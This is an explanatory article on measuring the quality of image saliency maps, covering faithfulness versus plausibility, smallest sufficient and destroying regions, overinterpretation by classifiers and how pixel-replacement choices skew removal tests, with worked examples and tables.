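# Measuring the quality of image saliency maps: why no single metric suffices, and what a good saliency model should satisfy

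## What a saliency map is and why its quality is hard to define

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, laid over a picture, that marks which parts of the picture mattered to an image classifier's answer. Most software displays it as a heat map. Researchers use saliency maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, and developers of medical classifiers put them next to predictions, hoping a doctor will notice when the marked area makes no sense. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the many procedures for making these maps give different results for the same picture and classifier. Users therefore need some measure of quality to decide which map to believe. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) proposed one in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, but first conceded that there is "no single obvious metric".

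### Classifiers, maps and masks

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each class it can recognise. ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of this research, usually has 1,000 classes. The raw outputs can take any value, and a function called softmax usually turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_c$ is the raw output for class $c$, its probability is $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where the sum is over all classes. The class score for $c$ is either $z_c$ or $p_c$. The choice can matter because the probability of "husky" may fall when evidence for "wolf" appears in the image, even if the raw output for "husky" stays the same.

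A saliency map gives each pixel or region a number for how much it mattered to a model's score for one class. The same photo has a different map for every class. When Dabkowski and Gal made a map for the class "desk" from a photo that also showed a cat, the map left the cat out. Their map for "Irish setter" was empty when the photo didn't contain one. Some methods give only positive numbers, while others also give negative ones to regions that count against the class.

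A mask is a map with values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. It is applied by multiplying the image and mask pixel by pixel, $E = X \odot M$, where $X$ is the image, $M$ the mask and $E$ the edited result. A pixel with mask value 1 is unchanged, and a pixel with value 0 becomes a flat colour. Any saliency map can be turned into a mask by choosing a cut-off, keeping everything above it and blanking out the rest (or the reverse). Most tests of saliency maps begin with this step.

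Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and treat pixels with a large effect as important. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients at the last layer of the network whose values still correspond to positions in the image, which makes its maps coarse. Occlusion methods hide one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score drops. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network, a saliency model, to produce a mask for any image in one pass. It handles more than a hundred images a second, whereas searching for a good mask normally takes more than a hundred steps per image.

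### A map that looks wrong may be right

Dabkowski and Gal motivate saliency maps with the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow. A classifier could identify every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the animal. Measuring its accuracy would not reveal this, because the test photos come from the same collection and also show polar bears in snow.

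If a classifier recognizes polar bears by the snow around them, its saliency map for "polar bear" should highlight the snow and leave the bear dark. Most people would think this map was broken, though it correctly shows what a bad classifier relies on. A map with a crisp outline of the bear would look much better but would be false. So nobody can grade a map just by looking at it unless they already know what the classifier does.

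Dabkowski and Gal took the idea from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who deliberately built such a classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained it on 20 hand-picked photos, with snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and the students saw the same photos twice. No group saw an uninformative map for comparison, a gap that Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later criticised in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Still,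 maps that pointed away from the animal produced a large increase in the number of students who mentioned snow.

*DEXTER* (2025) presents a method for describing in words what a vision model has learned. The classifier in the paper was not deliberately biased, but none of its five most important features for the class "dog sled" includes a sled.

Results from real photos of polar bears resemble the thought experiment but should be interpreted cautiously. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions and can classify a photo by picking the class name that fits best. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears photographed on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. However, Wang and colleagues kept only those animals and backgrounds for which this same model's accuracy varied by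 more than five percentage points, so some drop was guaranteed. Photos on grass can also differ from photos on snow in pose, distance and much else.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested another CLIP model on the same dataset. It got 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but background errors made up a similarly small share in both groups, 6.23% and 7.26%. The model confused two similar animals far more often. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) gives similar evidence, since CLIP models still did worse on the hard photos when the animals stood against plain grey.

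Accuracy alone, then, does not reveal what a classifier used, which is the reason for wanting saliency maps in the first place. But look at how Agarwal and colleagues sorted the errors. They computed saliency maps with a method of their own and checked whether each map fell on the animal or on the background. Their percentages are only as good as those maps. (The grey-background result does not have this weakness, since it needs no map.)

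### No true map to compare with

If we had the true map of what a classifier used, we could measure the quality of a given saliency map by its distance from the true one. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a real test of a saliency metric would also need true maps, which are what saliency methods are meant to estimate. They tried to construct some from artificial images that followed known rules, but this worked only with very simple networks, and the results did not resemble those from larger ones.

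This may seem strange, because anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and repeat every step of the calculation. Colin and colleagues note that the complete list of parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation, but far too complex for anyone to understand. A saliency map drastically summarizes the calculation as one number per pixel, even though the calculation itself isn't divided up by pixel.

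Suppose a classifier answers "polar bear" if it finds snow or a white muzzle, and a photo contains both. Hiding either one leaves the answer unchanged, but hiding both changes it. One can defend saying that the snow didn't matter, since the answer survives without it, that it mattered completely, since snow alone is enough, or that it deserves half the credit, since the muzzle contributes equally. No further fact about the network would decide between these. Heat maps presuppose that the different parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is false here. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they wrote about language models. Dabkowski and Gal define the salient region both as the smallest part that suffices for recognition and as the smallest part whose removal prevents it. On photos like this one,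 the two definitions select different regions, because either feature is enough for recognition but both must be removed to prevent it.

Checking mathematically that a map has the properties any good map must have is not enough to establish its quality, as Tomsett and colleagues explain. A map that gives every pixel in the image the same value is useless, but it meets all these requirements. It is conservative (its values add up to the class score), continuous (a small change in the image never makes it jump), and the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

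The remaining option is to experiment by changing the image according to the map, running the classifier again and checking whether the score changes as it should. Nearly all the metrics in use do some version of this as a substitute for the missing comparison with a true map, but they do not agree with one another. In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues tested several on a small network that sorted tiny images into ten classes, and concluded that metrics meant to capture the same property were not measuring the same thing. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans and found that the methods' ranking still depended on how they removed the marked patches.

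### Three questions under one word

Part of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by a good map, rather than from removal. They may mean that it reflects what the classifier used, marks the object, or helps somebody with a task.

The first of these is called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The snow map is faithful but implausible, while a neat outline of the bear would be plausible but unfaithful for the same classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg think this second combination may be the worst. They imagine a judge who believes that such an explanation shows how a model reached its prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

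How well a saliency map marks the object is a measure of plausibility, though it looks more objective because it can be computed. The map is compared with an outline or box that a person drew to show where they see the object. If the classifier uses something outside that region, a faithful map will highlight it and score lower.

Usefulness is a separate quality, and a benefit to users does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Nor does a high faithfulness score show that a map is useful. In experiments with 1,150 people, Colin and colleagues found that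 no faithfulness metric predicted which maps would help people anticipate a classifier's answers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, likewise holds that automated metrics cannot establish whether maps are useful.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined all three questions for Grad-CAM maps. They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from one hospital, tested it there and at sites in two countries, and made Grad-CAM maps of its decisions.

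The maps did fairly well on faithfulness. When the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random numbers, the new maps were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (0.030), so the originals depended on what the network had learned. In a network of this design, the map is tied even more closely to the output, because this type of map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. Some marked pixels may still not have mattered, because the map is coarse and each cell draws on a wide area of the image.

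The maps marked the object poorly. The peak of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding in 57.5% of cases, while other radiologists, asked to mark the same findings with a single point, hit the outline in 88.8%. The maps also barely helped to catch errors. The researchers built an error detector from the network's own confidence, then added a measure of how far each map concentrated on the chest. The detector's accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, never rose by more than 0.011. This is not very surprising, because a map only rearranges the network's score and so adds little information to it.

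A low hit rate also doesn't show whether the map or the classifier is at fault. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) found that the peaks of Grad-CAM maps hit 58% of cancers in mammograms of non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Yet in at least 94% of the images, blotting out the pixels that a map ranked highest lowered the classifier's score more than blotting out those it ranked lowest, which is a modest sign that the maps were faithful to the classifier. Jaheen then filled in the tumours and found that the classifiers relied on them less in dense breasts. Some of the maps that missed a tumour were therefore probably accurate, because the classifier was using something else.

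The opposite case, a map that makes sense to people but reflects the classifier poorly, is easy to produce from human attention. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) took maps of where people directed their attention while they classified images or explained the classification, and scored them as if they were explanations of a network. These maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps.

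Even faithfulness can cover several questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and that "why a husky?", "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "why a dog?" call for different maps of the same photo. Fur texture may be relevant to the second question but not to the third. Some researchers now report more than one number. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) scores faithfulness and the marking of the object separately, on the grounds that no single metric captures the quality of an explanation. Separate scores do not help a user choose between two maps when each wins on one score.

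"Saliency" also has an older use, for the task of predicting where people will look in a picture. Eye trackers can record where people actually look, so the ground truth is available, but researchers still had the same dispute over metrics.

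## Two definitions of the salient region: what suffices and what destroys

Dabkowski and Gal define the salient region in two ways. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone lets the classifier recognise the class with confidence. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents the classifier from doing so.

To write them down exactly, let $R$ be a set of pixels in the image. Let $f_c(R)$ be the class score for class $c$ when the pixels in $R$ keep their values and a replacement, such as black or blur, fills the rest. Let $\bar{R}$ be all the pixels outside $R$. Then

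$$R \text{ is sufficient if } f_c(R) \ge t_s, \qquad R \text{ is destroying if } f_c(\bar{R}) < t_d,$$

where $t_s$ is the lowest score that counts as confident, and recognition counts as destroyed below $t_d$. The smallest region of either kind is the one with the fewest pixels. Both definitions depend on the replacement, which can itself push the score up or down.

Dabkowski and Gal set no threshold for "confident", and researchers have since chosen very different ones. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses 90% of the score on the whole image. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, adapted the idea to programs that outline objects, and required the new outline to overlap the old one by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal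 Explanations in Image Classification*, first define a region as sufficient if the class still has the highest probability, however low. In one of their examples, the classifier ResNet50 gives "washbasin" a probability of 0.6 on the whole photo and 0.04 on the sufficient region. With a thousand classes, 0.04 can be the highest probability, but few people would call it confident. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a version that also requires a chosen fraction of the original score.

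### The seal photo and the two games

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the difference with a photo of seals. The smallest sufficient region they found is tiny and leaves only one seal visible, including parts of its face with the whiskers. They note that even a person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier labels it a seal with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region is much larger, presumably because any seal left in view could keep the classifier's score high. Dabkowski and Gal would like one region that does well on both definitions.

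They found these regions with a procedure from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, who had described the same two ideas as games. In the deletion game, the aim is to make the class score collapse by removing as little as possible. In the preservation game, the aim is to keep the score up while retaining as little as possible. If $m$ is a mask and $\Phi(X; m)$ is the image $X$ after the mask has done its work, the two games are

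$$\text{deletion: } \min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(X; m)), \qquad \text{preservation: } \min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(X; m)).$$

Here $\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1$ adds up how much the mask removes, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ how much it keeps. Instead of a threshold, both formulas use $\lambda$ to set how much the score must change to justify each additional pixel. With $\lambda = 0.001$, removing another hundred pixels is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.1. Fong and Vedaldi solved the deletion game by gradient descent, adjusting the mask in 300 small steps, each in the direction that most improves the objective.

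For a photo of the class "chocolate sauce", their deletion mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They checked by hand that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did, and suggested that ImageNet's photos of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. They also mistakenly described the spoon as a "minimally sufficient" part. The deletion game shows that the score drops without the spoon, which doesn't establish that the classifier would predict chocolate sauce from a picture of the spoon alone.

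*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, across its experiments, the deletion game generally needed fewer pixels than the preservation game. Destroying a prediction therefore doesn't always take more pixels than preserving it, as the seals example might suggest.

### A toy classifier

An imaginary classifier shows how both results can occur. Suppose an image has three parts, A, B and C, and C has no effect on the score. In the "either" case, A or B alone is enough for recognition, like the snow and the muzzle in the polar bear example. In the "both needed" case, recognition requires both A and B.

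| Visible parts (with or without C) | Score, "either" | Score, "both needed" |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A score of at least 0.85 counts as confident, and a score below 0.5 means the prediction is destroyed. In the "either" case, A alone is sufficient, but removing A leaves the score at 0.9, so destroying the prediction requires removing both A and B. The smallest sufficient region therefore has one part, and the smallest destroying region has two. In the "both needed" case, the score reaches 0.85 only when A and B are both present, and removing either one lowers it to 0.1. The smallest sufficient region then has two parts, and the smallest destroying region has one.

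More generally, if an image has $n$ relevant parts and the classifier needs any $k$ of them, the smallest sufficient region has $k$ parts. The smallest destroying region has $n - k + 1$, because removal must leave fewer than $k$. If a photo shows six seals and any one is enough for recognition, all six must be removed to prevent it. If the classifier needed all six, removing one would be enough. The relative size of the two regions therefore depends on how redundant the evidence in the photo is.

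A user who sees only one region can't tell whether the classifier needs both parts of the object or just one of them. A map that marks only part A could show the smallest region that suffices for a classifier that needs either part, or the smallest region whose removal destroys the classification for one that needs both. These two classifiers behave very differently.

One could ask for a region that is both sufficient and destroying, as Dabkowski and Gal wish. In both versions of the toy classifier, that region is A plus B, so it marks everything relevant but doesn't distinguish the two versions. Such a region, which Kelly and Chockler call "complete", can also be large. When they also required it to reproduce the original confidence, it covered about 53% of the image on average, compared with about 4% for a region that only had to be sufficient. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals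 using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies both notions to medical images.

### Several right answers for one photo

In the "either" case there are two smallest sufficient regions, A and B. A map that shows only A satisfies the definition, and so does one that shows only B, though A and B share no pixels. Real photos often have several such regions too. To handle this, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* blurs out different combinations of segments and collects as many minimal sufficient sets as its search can find for each photo.

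"Minimal" is weaker than "smallest". A minimal region stops meeting its definition if any part is removed, but a smaller region elsewhere may also meet it. *FAME* (2026) gives an example with three inputs, where the second and third together guarantee the answer but neither does so alone. That pair is minimal, but it is not the smallest explanation, because the first input alone also guarantees the answer. A search that removes inputs until it can remove no more may end at the pair.

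Searching every possible region would take too long for images of normal size. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a region meets their definition of a minimal sufficient region is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A published "smallest" region is therefore only the smallest that a particular search found, and its size can depend heavily on the search. Kelly and Chockler built sufficient regions by adding pixels in order of importance, as ranked by three different tools. With their own tool, ReX, the regions averaged about 4% of the image over three classifiers. With LIME, which hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple model to the scores, they averaged about 14%. With Grad-CAM, they took up about 5% of the image on ResNet50 and about 61% on another classifier, Swin.

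### Why the two regions usually overlap

The two definitions are more closely related than these examples suggest. If both use the same threshold $t$, and the score never falls when more of the image becomes visible, then every destroying region shares at least one pixel with every sufficient region. To see why, suppose a sufficient region $S$ and a destroying region $D$ have no pixel in common. Removing $D$ leaves all of $S$ visible, so the score is at least $f_c(S)$, which is at least $t$. But because $D$ is destroying, removing it must bring the score below $t$, which is a contradiction.

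The converse also holds under these assumptions. If a region overlaps every sufficient region, removing it leaves no sufficient region intact, so the score falls below $t$ and the region is destroying. The smallest destroying region is therefore the smallest set of pixels that overlaps every sufficient region. In the "either" case, A and B are each sufficient, so the set must include both. In the "both needed" case, the only minimal sufficient region is A plus B, so removing either part is enough.

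With separate thresholds of 0.85 for a sufficient region and 0.5 for a destroying one, every destroying region still overlaps every sufficient region. But a region that overlaps every sufficient one isn't necessarily destroying, because removing it might leave the score at 0.7, between the two thresholds.

This relation is well known in formal explainability, a field that proves what a classifier will do instead of testing it on edited inputs. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) study two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the classifier's answer, whatever values the other inputs take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can change the answer when only those inputs are changed. They prove that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of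 the contrastive ones, meaning that it shares at least one input with each of them and would no longer do so if any input were removed. Likewise, every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. The proof uses Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis.

Ignatiev and colleagues' running example is a decision tree that predicts whether somebody will read a text or skip it. The person reads a text if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. If a text has all three properties, "short" and "new thread" together guarantee that the person reads it, and so do "short" and "known author". Ignatiev and colleagues mention only the first combination, but their rules give both. To change the prediction, one can make the text long, or change both the thread and the author. Each way of guaranteeing the answer shares a property with each way of changing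 it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has an even simpler example, which matches the "both needed" case. Two features together form the only abductive explanation, and each by itself is a contrastive one.

Because of this duality, one can find the smallest abductive explanation by working back from contrastive ones, which *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes is often faster than looking for it directly. More importantly for saliency maps, the duality implies that an input appears in at least one abductive explanation exactly when it appears in at least one contrastive explanation (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). The two definitions therefore agree on which parts are relevant. In the toy classifier these are A and B, but not C, and the definitions disagree only on how many of them to mark.

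The agreement can still be of little practical help. In the photo with six seals, the region that suffices makes up only a sixth of the region that destroys. An overlap metric would therefore give two correct maps a poor score.

### When showing more lowers the score

The formal definitions don't need the assumption that the score never falls. An abductive explanation must hold whatever values the remaining inputs take, so fixing more of them can't undo the guarantee. This requirement is much stricter than passing a test with one replacement, and it produces larger regions. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares the two approaches on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The abductive explanations covered large connected areas, while the regions from the paper's own mask-based method kept only 1–2% of the pixels. The smaller regions passed an easier test, so the difference in size is not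 evidence that they are more faithful, although the paper interprets it that way.

The strict definition has the opposite effect on destroying regions, because a single harmful change is enough. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from generated ones. In one real digit, they found many pixels, mostly near the image's edge, that could each change the classifier's answer if set to some other value. Generated digits sometimes have a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had evidently learned to detect them. Setting one pixel to its most damaging value is quite different from what most people mean by removing part of an image.

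The assumption matters for mask-based tests because they use one replacement at a time, and real classifiers violate it. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box on the back bumper of a truck, the score for the truck rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Kelly and Chockler found that ResNet50 could correctly classify a photo of a ladybird from a small set of its pixels. Adding a few more pixels from the same photo (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the answer to a young newt, although ResNet50 recognised the ladybird in the whole photo.

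For such a classifier, a sufficient region and a destroying region need not overlap. Kelly and Chockler show that, for any classifier, a region overlaps every destroying region if it meets a stricter definition of sufficiency, which requires it to stay sufficient no matter how much of the rest of the image is visible. The ladybird pixels would not meet this definition.

### Tiny regions that people cannot recognise

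If a sufficient region only has to be small, it can consist of a few scattered pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, they masked pixels one at a time with the average colour of all images, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the score least, and kept the pixels that lasted longest. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for the classifiers to be 99% confident.

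Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of each photo, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and measured the accuracy of three types of network. They also trained new networks on only these sparse images.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photos (%) | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full photos | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Trained on full photos, tested on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
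| Trained on full photos, tested on a random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The networks lost almost no accuracy on the selected pixels, and were on average slightly more confident than on the full photos. Four human participants looked at 100 photos reduced to the selected 5% of pixels and named the right class only 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Four people is a small sample, but the gap between them and the networks is very large.

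On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident. For a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Over a random sample of 1,000 images, they clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. However, ImageNet was too large for their original search, so they used a faster one based on gradients. On CIFAR-10, the faster search also tended to select pixels near the borders and gave different locations from the original search, so the clustering on ImageNet may come partly from the search method.

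### A fault in the definition or a fact about the classifier

Carter and colleagues argue that the sparse pixels are genuine signals in the data. They point out that the new networks, trained on the selected pixels alone, did about as well as networks trained on full photos, even when a different type of network had selected the pixels. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the standard version trained on full photos.

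The problem with this evidence is that the network that selected the pixels had seen the entire test photo and kept those that supported its own answer. The selection can therefore encode the answer in a pattern that a new network learns to decode. Another result from Carter and colleagues fits this reading. One ResNet18 classified the pixels selected for it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on full photos in the same way, reached only 25.8% on them. If those pixels held an ordinary signal for the class, the second network would probably have learned it too. They argue instead that the data contain many such signals and each network learns its own.

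The experiment with random pixels avoids the problem because it involves no selection. Networks trained on a random 5% of each photo's pixels were right about half the time, five times as often as guessing would be. So even a small random sample of pixels contains substantial real information about the class, though much less than the selected pixels appeared to contain.

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) raises a more damaging objection. It took four random ImageNet photos and five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel", and used the gradient method to search each photo for pixels sufficient for each label. Every search found a sparse set of pixels that made the classifier more than 90% confident in the label. Four photos are a small sample, but enough to show the problem. If the classifier puts a photo in another class, pixels that suffice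 for "shovel" can't explain its answer. Carter and colleagues had argued that their finding differs from adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, because their pixels keep their original values. But blanking out 95% of a photo also alters it, and there are so many ways to do this that a search can find one that fools the classifier.

More recent classifiers also need only a small part of an image. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to find sufficient pixels for 15 ImageNet classifiers. EVA Giant, a network with a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average, while three Inception networks needed 23–25%. The regions for the best networks of each type overlapped little, averaging between 0.14 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting,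 or that some networks may cope better with images that are mostly blank.

Kelly and colleagues found that Inception v3 needed 24% of the image just to keep the right class ranked first, whereas Carter and colleagues got it to 90% confidence with 9%. The photos and the exact versions of the network differed, but the search methods probably account for much of the gap, since ReX starts with large blocks and splits them while the gradient method can pick scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues also found smaller sufficient regions on photos that the classifier got wrong, but Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by about 2.6% of the image area. The size of a sufficient region is therefore not yet a reliable sign of error.

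Overinterpretation is a true finding about how these classifiers respond to masked images. Carter and colleagues ran the classifier on each region to confirm that it sufficed, and a classifier that is 99% sure about a scatter of dots has a defect. But the sufficiency definition fails to show that the dots produced the answer on the full photo, because it tests the region only with everything else removed. Removing the dots from the full photo wouldn't settle the matter either. If the score stayed high, the dots might be irrelevant, or they might be relevant but have a substitute, like part A in the "either" case.

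One remedy is to require that a region stay sufficient as other parts of the image return, which leads to larger regions and more work. Another is to allow only smooth, connected shapes. Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask and penalised abrupt changes in it, which mostly removes tiny scattered regions. Carter and colleagues object to methods that favour what people expect to see. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, a method that can only return neat shapes will hide this. The accuracy of networks trained on random pixels suggests that such a classifier is possible, so the neater maps are somewhat less faithful.

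## How parts of an image are removed, and what removal adds

Finding a sufficient or destroying region requires removing part of an image, which is strictly speaking impossible. A classifier takes in a fixed grid of numbers, every position must contain one, and no value is reserved for missing content. Zero, for example, often stands for black, which could be the actual colour of a cat in the image. A removal test therefore replaces pixels with new content, and the score depends on that content as well as on the loss of the old.

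Dabkowski and Gal describe this as introducing new evidence. If a patch is painted green, for example, the classifier may treat it as grass, which can raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". They write removal as

$$E = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M),$$

where $X$, $M$ and $E$ are again the photo, the mask and the edited image, and $A$ is an alternative image that supplies the replacement. At a mask value of 0.3, the result is 30% photo and 70% replacement. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to plain multiplication, $X \odot M$.

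### Colours, blur and noise

The simplest choice for $A$ is a constant colour, usually black or the average colour of the dataset. (Many programs subtract the average before they run the classifier, so "zero" in a paper may mean a dull grey.) A constant colour removes all detail inside the patch but creates sharp edges around it. It also fails to remove things that already have that colour, so painting over a black dog in black leaves its silhouette intact.

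Removing pixels can change a classifier's prediction even when most of the image's content stays visible. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show examples of this in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, where they blanked out randomly chosen pixels, blurred them or set them to the average colour. When they instead removed the pixels that saliency maps ranked highest, the new predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

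This makes a falling score hard to interpret. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked ImageNet photos for the network VGG-16, once in the order given by Grad-CAM and once in random order. The score fell faster with the random order. A random order contains no information about the classifier, so the faster fall must come from the damage that scattered holes do to an image. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photo, ranked first in the usual tests on convolutional networks. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the same effect helps it, because its maps tend to be scattered.

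Blurring a patch avoids sharp edges and keeps it similar to its surroundings. However, blur removes little from photos without much fine detail, such as the seashores and mountains that Dabkowski and Gal mention. Blurred snow, for example, still looks a lot like snow. Noise destroys more but adds its own texture. Another option is to draw replacement pixels at random from the photo's own range of brightness values. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, consider this more realistic than black or blur, though it can still leave artifacts.

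### Masks that fool the classifier

The mask can also introduce evidence, even when the replacement is harmless. Dabkowski and Gal made a mask that changed a photo of a tabby cat so slightly that people could hardly notice. The classifier had recognised the cat with high confidence, but after the mask it no longer did. This is an excellent result in the deletion game, because the score collapsed and almost nothing was removed. But the mask is worthless as an explanation, because it only turned the photo into an adversarial example.

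The formula shows how this happens and why a different $A$ makes it harder. The change to the photo is

$$E - X = (A - X) \odot (1 - M).$$

When $A$ is zero, small variations in the mask $M$ can darken any bright pixel by any small amount, which is enough to add a fine pattern to the photo $X$. When $A$ is a blurred copy of the photo, the mask can only move each pixel towards the average of its neighbours. In smooth areas $A$ and $X$ are nearly equal, so the mask can add almost no pattern there.

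Dabkowski and Gal also penalise masks that vary abruptly from one pixel to the next. Their penalty, called total variation, is

$$TV(M) = \sum_{i,j} (M_{i,j} - M_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (M_{i,j} - M_{i+1,j})^2.$$

A low-resolution mask, enlarged to the size of the photo, has a similar effect. Finally, while training their saliency model, Dabkowski and Gal choose $A$ at random every time they apply a mask, using a strongly blurred copy of the photo half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise. The saliency model then can't rely on a pattern that works with only one replacement. They say that this greatly improved the masks, but admit that artifacts may still occur. Random replacement also doesn't settle which replacement is right. If blur and colour each distort the score in their own way, mixing them combines those distortions.

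### How the replacement decides which map wins

A classifier doesn't have to be complicated for the replacement to matter. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ by the value $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i).$$

A deletion test replaces pixels one at a time in the map's order and averages or sums the outputs after each replacement. A lower total counts as better. The drop from the first pixel affects all $d$ outputs, the drop from the second affects $d-1$, and the drop from the last affects only one. The total is therefore lowest when the largest drops come first, so the map that scores best ranks pixels by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The tester's choice of replacement values $r$ therefore affects which map scores best.

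For a three-pixel image $x = (1, 5, 2)$, weights $w = (3, 1, 2)$ and $b = 0$, the output on the full image is 12. The table shows the output after each removal, for two removal orders and three kinds of replacement.

| Order of removal | Set to 0 | Darken by 1 | Add noise with mean 0.5 (average output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 2, 3, 1 | 7, 3, 0 (total 10) | 11, 9, 6 (total 26) | 12.5, 13.5, 15 (total 41) |
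| Pixels 1, 3, 2 | 9, 5, 0 (total 14) | 9, 7, 6 (total 22) | 13.5, 14.5, 15 (total 43) |

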